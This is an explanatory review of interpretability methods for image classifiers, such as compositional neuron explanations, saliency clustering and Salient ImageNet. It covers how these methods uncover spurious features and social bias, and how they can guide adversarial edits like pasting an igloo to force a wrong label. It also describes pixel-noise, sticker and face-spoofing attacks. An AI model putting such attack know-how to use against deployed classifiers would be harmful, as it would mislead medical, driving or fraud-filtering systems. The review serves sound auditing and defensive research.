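# Explanation methods for image classifiers: finding bias and helping attackers

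## How image classifiers are explained, and how they go wrong

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as "cow", "stop sign" or "pneumonia". Developers train it on pictures that people have labeled, adjusting millions of numbers inside the network until most of its answers match the labels. Nobody specifies which features of a picture the network should rely on, so people have to find out after training by using an explanation method, a procedure that shows which features a classifier, or a part of it, responds to. Auditors use these methods to find cases where a network relies on the wrong features, so that they can report or repair the flaw. Attackers can use the same knowledge to choose what to put in a picture to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

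Such errors matter most where other decisions depend on the classifier's output. Hospitals use classifiers to help read scans, carmakers use them to recognize road signs, and online services use them to filter out banned pictures and fraudulent pages. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare diagnostics, autonomous vehicles and surveillance as fields that these models have changed.

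### From picture to class scores

Wan and colleagues divide a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into an answer. The extractor is a stack of layers made up of units, also called neurons. Each unit responds to some visual pattern. Its response, the activation, is high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colors, and units in late layers to textures and parts of objects.

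In many networks the head does nothing more than add. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score of class *c* as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the activation of unit *k*, totaled over the whole picture, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that training has given that unit for that class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.

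Suppose, for example, that a classifier with two classes and three units in its last layer is given two pictures of the same cow.

| Unit responds to | Weight for "cow" | Weight for "camel" | Activation: cow in a meadow | Activation: cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horned head | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sand | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Score for "cow"** | | | **7** | **1** |
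| **Score for "camel"** | | | **−1** | **8** |

In the meadow, "cow" scores 2×2 + 1×3 = 7, and the classifier picks it with a probability above 99.9 percent. On the beach, the head contributes the same amount, but the sand subtracts three points from "cow" and adds six to "camel". The classifier therefore picks "camel" by almost as wide a margin.

Real networks have far more units, which makes the sum hard to read. A common network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, adds up 2,048 features for every class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted the network's last layer so that each class used 20 to 30 features, and accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. They then showed people five of the features behind an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the network would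 score highest for it. People chose correctly 63 percent of the time with the refitted layer and 36 percent with the original, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

CLIP, a newer kind of model that OpenAI released in 2021, also classifies pictures with a weighted sum. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user types in the class names. For each name, the model multiplies the picture's numbers by the name's numbers, which serve as the weights, and adds up the results. Developers also build encoders of this type into larger systems, including chatbots that accept pictures, so a flaw in the encoder can affect products whose users never see a class label.

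### What a person can see of the model

Which explanation methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels. With black-box access, a person can submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access is full access, which includes the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how much a small change in one number would change another) and the ability to train the model further. Gray-box access lies between the two and takes many forms. The form that matters most for explaining classifiers gives only the internal activations.

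Security researchers define levels of access slightly differently, so "gray-box" access may not cover the same things in an audit as in an attack. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access. It uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows, for instance, a network's architecture but not its weights.

### Kinds of explanation

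The most common output is a saliency map, a heatmap over one picture that marks the regions that most affected the classifier's decision. *CE-FAM* (2025) groups the methods for making these maps by whether they use gradients, activations, or the effect of altering the picture. The oldest gradient method computes how strongly the class score depends on each pixel. Zhou and colleagues instead split the score among positions in the picture by applying the class weights to the activations at each position before summing them. For the invented cow on the beach, the map for "camel" would show six of the eight points on the sand and two on the animal's head.

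That trick works only for networks with a suitable last layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to many others. The method requires white-box access because it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each unit's activations. It averages this gradient over the picture and uses the average as the unit's weight. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and discards negative values, which probably belong to other classes.

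Other saliency methods need only the classifier's outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the simplest, which covers one part of the picture, runs the classifier again, and checks whether its answer changes. *RISE* (2018) refined the idea with random masks that each hide patches of the picture. It records the classifier's confidence for each mask, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left confidence high. RISE needs many queries. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of classifiers for factory inspection, used 4,000 masks for its maps, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

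A saliency map shows where the evidence for a classification is in an image, but not what that evidence is. If the map highlights a cow's flank, the cause could be the hide's color, its texture or the shape of the body. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) note, citing earlier work, that saliency maps can also mislead (*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*).

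A neuron description is a word, formula or sentence stating what makes a single neuron respond. The usual method is to run many images through the network, collect the image regions where the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common. Wan and colleagues describe two well-known versions: Network Dissection, which scores how well a neuron matches each of a list of human concepts, and MILAN, which writes a phrase in ordinary language. The method requires only activations, so gray-box access is enough. It works less well for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, because a single word covers only part of what activates them.

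A third kind of explanation is a synthetic image. Starting from noise or a blank image, a program follows the gradients to gradually change the pixels until they activate a chosen unit or class as strongly as possible. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented both this technique and the gradient saliency map. The technique requires white-box access, and the resulting images describe the network in general rather than its response to a particular photograph. They are also often hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues found this with standard networks and took the images in their main text from networks trained to resist attack, whose features look more familiar to people.

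A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a model to give another result. For a rejected loan, Vadillo and colleagues explain, it might be that a higher income would have led to approval. For an image classifier, it is an edited version of the image that the classifier puts in another class. Early methods edited specific regions, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), and later ones alter a learned description of the image, which allows more controlled changes. Anyone with black-box access can edit an image by hand and test the result, but searching for the smallest effective edit is much quicker with gradients.

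### Spurious features and social bias

A spurious feature often appears with a class in the training data but doesn't determine whether something belongs to that class. The standard example is grass in pictures of cows. People mostly photograph cows in pastures, so a network that responds to grass classifies many cow pictures correctly, and training doesn't discourage that response. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It labeled the one in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included terms for water and shore but no animal, and for another seaside scene it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

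The paper's main experiment gives stronger evidence than three photographs can. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, in the American Southwest. It mislabeled 19 percent of new pictures from those ten places and 41 percent of pictures of the same species from nine other places in the region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8 and 20 percent. The rate at new places was still more than double the rate at the original ones, so the scenery behind the animal cannot fully explain the gap. Researchers still use these pictures to test recognition in unfamiliar places, as *WildIng* (2026) does.

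The word "spurious" has several meanings. In statistics it describes a correlation without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used it in a causal sense. Most called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others did so because it causes social or ethical harm (80) or because a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

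In 2018 Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that it responded to a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. No physician would diagnose pneumonia from the token, but it does predict disease within those three hospitals, so testing the network on more X-rays from them would not expose the problem. An explanation method can show that a network responds to the token, but people have to judge whether that is a flaw, given the classifier's purpose.

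Social bias is a separate problem, in which a classifier's output or errors depend on traits such as sex or ethnicity where they should not matter. It can coincide with a misleading correlation. In CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, 95 percent of the blond people are women, and Bell and Wang report that networks trained on it to recognize hair color tend to use gender as a cue. But a classifier that relies on grass treats no social group unfairly, and social bias can occur without any misleading correlation. Bell and Wang point out that most nurses are women. A classifier that used sex to label nurses could therefore do well on new data and still treat male nurses unfairly. To catch this, an auditor has to compare results between groups as well as check whether accuracy holds up in new settings.

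### Adversarial examples

The cow on the beach is an accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the classic version the alteration is too faint for people to notice. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, state the attacker's task as an optimization problem: given a picture $x_0$ and a wrong class $c'$, find

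$$\min_x \; d(x, x_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) = c'$$

that is, the picture closest to the original that the classifier *f* puts in the wrong class. The solution is the original plus a thin layer of pixel noise. With white-box access an attacker can compute the noise from the gradients. With black-box access the attacker can estimate it from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent techniques, according to NIST, or compute it on a substitute model and hope that it carries over.

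Pixel noise is hard to use outside a computer because a camera has to pick it up from every angle and in any light. Liu and colleagues contrast it with attacks that replace part of the picture with something visible. NIST cites demonstrations in which researchers used printed eyeglass frames to defeat face recognition and black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. The harm from an attack depends on whether a person is monitoring the system. Vadillo and colleagues say that an altered traffic sign has dramatic consequences only if the driver fails to take over in time.

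Optimization produced the patterns on those glasses, which would be hard to describe. A feature-level attack instead uses visible features that a person can describe, such as an object or a texture. One type, the copy-paste attack, inserts one natural image into another to change the predicted class.

Outside the laboratory, attackers seem to favor visible changes. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or images of someone else. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing filter that judges web pages partly by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the filter had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing pixel noise.

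## How one explanation can serve both an auditor and an attacker

An auditor can use a description of what a neuron detects to find a flaw in a classifier, and an attacker can use the same description to predict which change to an image will exploit that flaw. Without it, an attacker can still crop or blur images by trial and error, but won't necessarily know why a change works. Mu and Andreas (2020) demonstrated both uses in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their program describes each neuron of a classifier with a logical formula. They read the formulas for signs that the classifier relied on the wrong features, then edited photographs by hand to exploit what they found.

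Mu and Andreas used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to classify the kind of scene in a picture, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". It was trained on Places365, a collection of labeled photographs. They described the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer, which feed directly into the class scores.

### Scoring a description

The method builds on Network Dissection, which matches each unit with a single concept. Both methods need photographs in which people have marked where each concept appears. Mu and Andreas used a set with 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colors. They ran these photographs through the network and enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the picture. They counted a unit as "firing" at the pixels where its activation was among its top 0.5 percent.

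A good description should cover the pixels where the unit fires and no others. The overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), measures this:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of pixels where the unit fires and $C$ is the set that the description covers. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

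Suppose there are ten image patches instead of millions of pixels. A unit fires on two green ponds, two brown rivers and a dark rock. It doesn't fire on a blue pond, a blue river, a blue sky, a meadow or a road. The ponds are labeled "water" and the rivers are labeled "river".

| Description | Patches covered | Covered patches where the unit fires | Patches in either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
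| water | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

Adding "river" to the formula covers two more patches where the unit fires, but also one where it doesn't. Excluding blue then removes both mistakes. The score stays below 1 because the formula doesn't cover the rock.

Unlike many other measures, IoU penalizes both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that fires only for pets. "Animal" gets a perfect score on a measure of how much of the unit's firing the description covers, and "dog" gets a perfect score on a measure of how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1. The paper tests 18 measures with two basic checks of this kind, and IoU is one of five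 that pass.

### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas's main addition was to let the program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It can't try every combination, because 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them give about 12 billion formulas of just three concepts. Instead, it uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every possible concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

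This shortcut, beam search, can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds it. Beam search had missed the best formula for 9 percent of units in a ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet (an older network) and 39 percent in DenseNet-161 (a deeper one). The loss in score was small. In the ResNet-18, the affected units averaged 0.073 instead of 0.077.

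A formula can also mislead without scoring any lower. Beam search once returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. None of the photographs showed a ball pit in a dining room, so there was no evidence for this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the photographs equally well without suggesting this. An auditor or attacker who took the first formula literally could draw the wrong conclusion about where a ball pit matters.

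The mean IoU across the ResNet-18's units was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 percent. One unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" actually responds to sports fields other than football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

Part of the increase comes from the formulas' extra length, which can raise IoU artificially, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Even the higher average is low, since the area where a typical formula and its unit overlap is only about a tenth of the area they cover together. Mu and Andreas suggest that the mismatch could come from noisy activations, unit errors, or concepts that nobody had labeled.

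They also inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts:

- Fifty responded to things with related names, such as various kinds of tower.
- Twenty-eight responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that it detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.
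- Ten responded to a narrower version of a labeled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The other 31 percent were polysemantic, including one that responded to both bookcases and fire stations. These proportions depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as related.

### From descriptions to edited photographs

A formula describes what makes a unit fire, but not which classes the unit supports. To find the classes, Mu and Andreas looked at the weights connecting units to classes, so anyone repeating the procedure needs the last layer's weights as well as the activations that gray-box access provides.

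Most of the strongest connections made sense. For instance, units for houses and staircases supported "fire escape". Other strong connections looked like mistakes, and Mu and Andreas used these to design their edits.

One unit with a large weight for "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Many natural pools are green or brown, but a swimming hole can also have blue water. Mu and Andreas took a photograph that the network labeled "swimming hole" and turned the water blue, which should stop the unit from firing and remove its contribution to that class's score. The network then labeled the photograph "grotto".

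The second edit switched on a unit that supported "clean room", the kind of dust-free room used to make computer chips. This unit also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the classifier's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

They called such edits "copy-paste" adversarial examples to distinguish them from attacks that use invisible noise. Later work, such as *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), uses the term only for attacks that insert one natural image into another. By that definition, the igloo is a copy-paste attack, but the blue water is a different kind of feature-level attack because it only changes a color.

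Mu and Andreas tried four edits and tested each edited picture on three other networks also trained on Places365. Mu (2020) lists each network's prediction in slides for a talk on the paper. All four networks had labeled the original photographs correctly.

| Original scene and edit | ResNet-18 (the network described) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole, water turned blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
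| Corridor, igloo added | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| Forest path, laundry machines added | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |
| Street, cradle added | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |

The edits changed the answer in 10 of the 12 trials on other networks, but only five of those trials gave the same wrong class as the ResNet-18. In three of the remaining cases the network named the pasted object, and "igloo" is a reasonable label for a picture with an igloo in it. An attack that depends on a particular wrong answer is therefore harder to transfer than one that only needs to change the answer.

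The pasted object's size and position also mattered. When it was too small, the classifier usually still predicted the original class. With larger objects, the igloo produced "clean room" quite reliably, while the cradle produced "fire escape" less often.

These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such edits are possible but not how often they succeed. In the reviews released by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, one reviewer called them "tantalizing examples" and noted the lack of large-scale measurements. Another pointed out that the paper had no experiment with end users, although it presents the method as an accessible way for them to produce such edits.

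### Flaws in the data and flaws in one model

Mu and Andreas interpret the two main edits differently. Because blue water caused errors in several networks, they suggest that those networks had picked up a bias in the training photographs. Only the ResNet-18 labeled the igloo "clean room", so they attribute that error to that model.

This is plausible, but four networks are weak evidence. All four are convolutional, so they could share a weakness because they process images in similar ways. A stronger test would keep the design the same and change the training data.

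Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison for ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They used one network to find candidate features, had people check them, and identified 322 spurious features across 233 classes. One was the bird feeder, which was fully visible in 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15 percent. For 100 of the features, they collected real pictures that contained the feature but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird.

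They tested how well various classifiers could tell these pictures from real examples of the class. A classifier scores 1 if it always gives the real example the higher probability, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A vision transformer, a design unlike any of the networks used to select the pictures, scored 0.850 after training on standard ImageNet. The same design scored 0.917 when it was first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. Changing the data therefore reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

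There is also evidence that some flaws are specific to a single model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting weights, among other things. They could perform very differently on corrupted pictures, even though they did about equally well on the ordinary training task. A spurious connection like the one between igloos and clean rooms could arise in the same way, but nobody has retrained that ResNet-18 with other seeds to check.

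Whether a flaw comes from a public dataset or from a single model matters to both auditors and attackers. If it comes from the dataset, an attacker can study a freely available network and try what they find on a private one trained on the same images. An auditor who finds such a flaw can warn everyone who uses the dataset, but each developer may have to repair their own model separately. If the flaw belongs to one model, an attacker probably needs to have access to that model or be able to query it. Retraining may remove the flaw but introduce others.

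### The dual-use argument in premises

Mu and Andreas present the edits as a way to probe a model's behavior. In their impact statement, they mention finding bias but not attacks, although an attacker could follow the same steps. The claim that explanation methods are dual use, meaning they can be used both to protect and to harm, depends on several premises.

Both uses require that the explanation identifies a feature that the classifier really relies on and should not. An attack also requires that:

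- the attacker can insert the feature into a picture that the classifier will see, or remove it;
- doing so changes the output in a way that helps the attacker;
- the explanation gives the attacker something that other means do not;
- the attacker can act before anyone repairs the classifier.

An audit also requires that:

- someone who is able to repair the classifier learns of the flaw;
- the repair works.

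The shared premise contains a factual claim and a value judgment, and people can dispute either. Mu and Andreas caution against the factual claim: a description isn't causal proof that a model encodes a concept, and the lack of one isn't proof that the model doesn't. The descriptions also cover only part of a unit's behavior. La Rosa and colleagues found that the formulas change with the range of activations considered, and that networks also use the lower activations in their decisions. It is therefore better to treat a formula as a hypothesis, which an edit can test.

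The edit is also an imperfect test, because pasting an igloo into a corridor hides part of the corridor and adds new edges and colors. To show that the igloo itself caused the change, an experimenter must paste other objects of the same size into the same place and compare the results. An auditor needs this control to explain the error correctly, but an attacker may only care that the edit works.

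The value judgment is whether the classifier should use the feature. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people use context too, and they call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when the object is absent. A feeder would therefore be harmful if it made the classifier predict "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was there, but not if it only made the classifier slightly more confident about a hummingbird that was.

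Missing labels are a particular problem for auditors. The original method can only use concepts that someone has marked in the photographs, so an auditor using it could miss a bias involving an unlabeled trait. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reduces this problem by having another model mark any concepts the user lists, though the user still has to think of the right ones.

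An attacker who uploads a picture can first edit it to insert a feature, but putting an object in front of someone else's camera is harder. The attacker also needs enough information to choose the feature. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that all six kinds of attack they considered were relevant in practice, but that research often assumed attackers had information they would rarely get.

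A changed label also has to benefit the attacker, and it's hard to see who would benefit from having a corridor labeled "clean room". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of who would carry it out and why. Mu and Andreas weren't making a claim about security, so they didn't need to meet this standard, but their examples can't establish a practical threat without meeting it.

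The most contested premise about attackers is that explanations give them something they couldn't get otherwise. An attacker with white-box access can use pixel noise without understanding any of the model's units. A description of those units may still help if the attack has to work in front of a camera or on a network the attacker can't inspect. But other tools can find visible features too. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that reproduced earlier copy-paste attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found hundreds of other easily described weaknesses without a human in the loop. An attacker with such a program may not need neuron descriptions.

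The remaining premises concern repair, and the dispute is over how quickly and how well it can be done. An outside auditor may find a flaw but be unable to change the model, and a developer who can change it may only partly fix the flaw. Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix, a method that stops the spurious features they had identified from adding to a class score and requires no retraining. On the scale where 1 is perfect, it raised the score of the network they had used to find the features from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The vision transformer that had learned from the larger dataset improved only from 0.917 to 0.925. After a repair like this, an attacker who knows about the bird feeder would probably succeed less often but could still succeed with some pictures.

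## The case that explanation methods mainly help to find bias

A spurious feature can do harm in ordinary use, whereas an attack happens only if someone has a reason to tamper with a picture. In ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, some pictures show a colorful band-aid next to the lesion, and all of these belong to the class melanocytic nevus, a harmless mole. A network trained on the collection can therefore learn that a band-aid means the lesion is harmless. It may then miss skin cancer in a patient who has a band-aid near the lesion.

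As with the metal token in the chest X-rays, accuracy scores don't reveal this kind of flaw. The test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a network can rely on band-aids and still score well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that such tests overestimate how well a model will do elsewhere, and that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered failures in models that had scored well.

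The core argument that explanation methods are mainly beneficial is that they reveal flaws that exist whether or not anyone looks for them and that the usual tests miss. The strength of this argument depends on what the audits have found.

### Clustering heatmaps over a whole dataset

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. An investigation in 1907 showed that it was reading the questioner's body language. Machine-learning researchers use the name for a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

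A single saliency map can expose such a model, but nobody can look through a million of them. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed grouping the maps by computer. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the idea to all of ImageNet, using a 16-layer network called VGG-16. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every training picture in a class. Their method starts from the class score and works backward through the network, dividing the score at each unit among the inputs that contributed to it.
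2. Sort the maps into groups of similar ones.
3. Give the class a separation score, which is high if the maps within each group are alike and the groups are far apart.
4. Look at the pictures in the most isolated groups of the highest-scoring classes.

An isolated group suggests that the network recognizes those pictures differently from the rest of the class. For "garbage truck", the pictures in one such group had the same watermark, which the maps highlighted. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the maps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. Many pictures of cartons had Chinese characters printed across the middle, and a group of mountain bike pictures had the same gray border.

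People still have to decide which groups show a flaw. For "swimming trunks", the two most isolated groups were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third revealed that the network was responding to bare male torsos.

Anders and colleagues checked the separation score by inspecting 103 classes by hand. A high score was a strong sign of an artifact, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had artifacts too. They found the same weakness when they trained ten networks on handwritten digits, coloring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. The clustering flagged the color in six networks. It missed the color in the network trained with colored eights, although that network often mistook other colored digits for eights. The method can therefore find flaws in a network but can't rule them out.

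Another experiment by Anders and colleagues suggests why looking inside the network matters. They put a small gray patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures in a training set. For comparison, they made a sabotaged set by putting the patch on pictures of other things and relabeling those pictures as airplanes. An existing detector, which looks for pictures with unusual activations, picked out the sabotaged pictures perfectly but did barely better than chance on the patched airplanes. The patch was only one of many signs that those pictures showed airplanes, so it was harder to detect. An accidental flaw can therefore be harder to find than a deliberate one. The experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps would have done better, since the researchers didn't run their clustering on the same pictures.

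### Removing the artifacts

Anders and colleagues also tried to stop networks from using the artifacts. One method adds the artifact to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that it no longer predicts a single class. The other needs no retraining. It first finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates pictures with the artifact from pictures without it. It then replaces each picture's activations *x* with

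$$h(x) = (I - vv^T)\,x + vv^T z$$

where *v* is that direction, with length 1, *z* is the average activation of pictures without the artifact, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula resets the amount of artifact to the level of a clean picture and leaves everything else alone. Suppose a layer has two units and only the second responds to band-aids. If a picture's activations are (3, 5) and the clean average is (2, 1), the result is (3, 1).

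They tried this filter on a network that had been trained on the skin lesions and was 82 percent accurate. First they added the band-aid direction to the activations for every picture. At the deepest layer they tested, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability of "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The filter brought both back close to their original values.

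This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter removes the same direction that the researchers had just added. Saliency maps of unaltered pictures with real band-aids are better evidence. They show that the network relied less on the band-aids and more on the lesions after filtering, but the paper includes only three such pictures.

The second practical test involved social bias. Adience is a collection of everyday photographs of faces, in which many men but few women wear shirt collars. A network trained on it to label people as male or female was 94 percent accurate but treated a collar as a sign of a man. The network was therefore more likely to mislabel a woman in a collared shirt.

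Filtering out the collar corrected 8.4 percent of the network's errors on men and 3.1 percent of its errors on women. It also introduced errors for 0.4 percent of the men and 0.9 percent of the women the network had labeled correctly. Those correct labels far outnumbered the errors, so overall accuracy fell. The researchers had learned the collar direction from pictures of men only, and the filter often missed collars on women, the group that this bias harms.

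Of the artifacts found with the clustering method, only those in ImageNet were new. Researchers already knew about the band-aids and had used saliency maps to identify some of the biases in Adience.

### Asking people which features belong

Clustering can show that a network treats some pictures differently, but it doesn't count the spurious features the network relies on for each class. Singla and Feizi (2021) set out to count them in *Salient ImageNet*, with the help of paid online workers. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" otherwise.

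They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose features are easier for people to recognize. The layer that feeds its class scores has 2,048 units, too many to check for every class. They therefore ranked the units by how much each contributes to a class on average:

$$\text{importance of unit } k \text{ for class } c = w_k^c \, \bar{F}_k$$

This is the unit's term in the class score, with its activation averaged over the images the network assigns to that class. The researchers kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs.

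Five workers judged each pair. They saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, heatmaps of those pictures, and versions altered to activate the unit even more. They said whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they called 160 of the units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

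To test other networks, Singla and Feizi added visual noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked, keeping the content recognizable. A standard network recognized 95.4 percent of the drakes (male ducks) in their set. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. The network therefore recognized drakes largely by their surroundings.

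Drakes were an extreme case. Across all classes, the four standard networks lost about as much accuracy when noise covered spurious regions as when it covered core ones. This is still a poor result, because a network that recognized the objects themselves should lose much more accuracy when noise covers those objects.

Neuhaus and colleagues extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They looked for combinations of units that vary most among the training pictures of a class, rather than examining single units. These combinations pick out different kinds of pictures, such as hummingbirds in flight and hummingbirds at feeders. For each class, a researcher looked at ten combinations and marked the ones that showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving the 322 features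 mentioned earlier.

Perhaps the best single argument for the auditor's side is that one person, looking at the right pictures, took less than two working days to list flaws in one of the field's most widely studied datasets. Ordinary testing would have missed many of these flaws. For example, networks had learned to label graffiti as "freight car", but a test set made up of pictures of the listed classes contains little graffiti without a freight car.

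The list is incomplete, however. An extended version of Salient ImageNet used looser criteria and contained 630 spurious features, but it had none for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later tested in detail, including "hummingbird" and "koala".

### Social bias in classifiers of faces

Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which don't occupy a particular region of the image. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) avoids this problem by editing an image of a face and checking which other classifiers' outputs change.

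They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a list of numbers *z* and turns the list back into a picture *D(z)*. To make a face look less like it is smiling to a "smiling" classifier $f_b$, the program changes the numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's output:

$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda \frac{\partial f_b(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

It increases the step size λ until the output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. It then shows the original and edited faces to a second classifier $f_1$, such as one for arched eyebrows, and compares the two changes:

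$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(D(z_\lambda)) - f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z_\lambda)) - f_b(D(z))}$$

Suppose the output for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the output for "arched eyebrows" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The relative change is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit had no effect on the second classifier, and a negative value means the two outputs moved in opposite directions. Cohen and colleagues describe the classifiers as black boxes, but the method needs white-box access to get their gradients. It doesn't need the training data.

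They applied the method to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, trained on the CelebA photographs. Some of the links they found differed from those in the data. "Male" and "big nose" went together in both the labels and the classifiers' outputs, but editing one had little effect on the other. An auditor who compared only outputs might have wrongly concluded that the classifier used one as a cue for the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly linked in the labels and outputs, but the edits linked them strongly.

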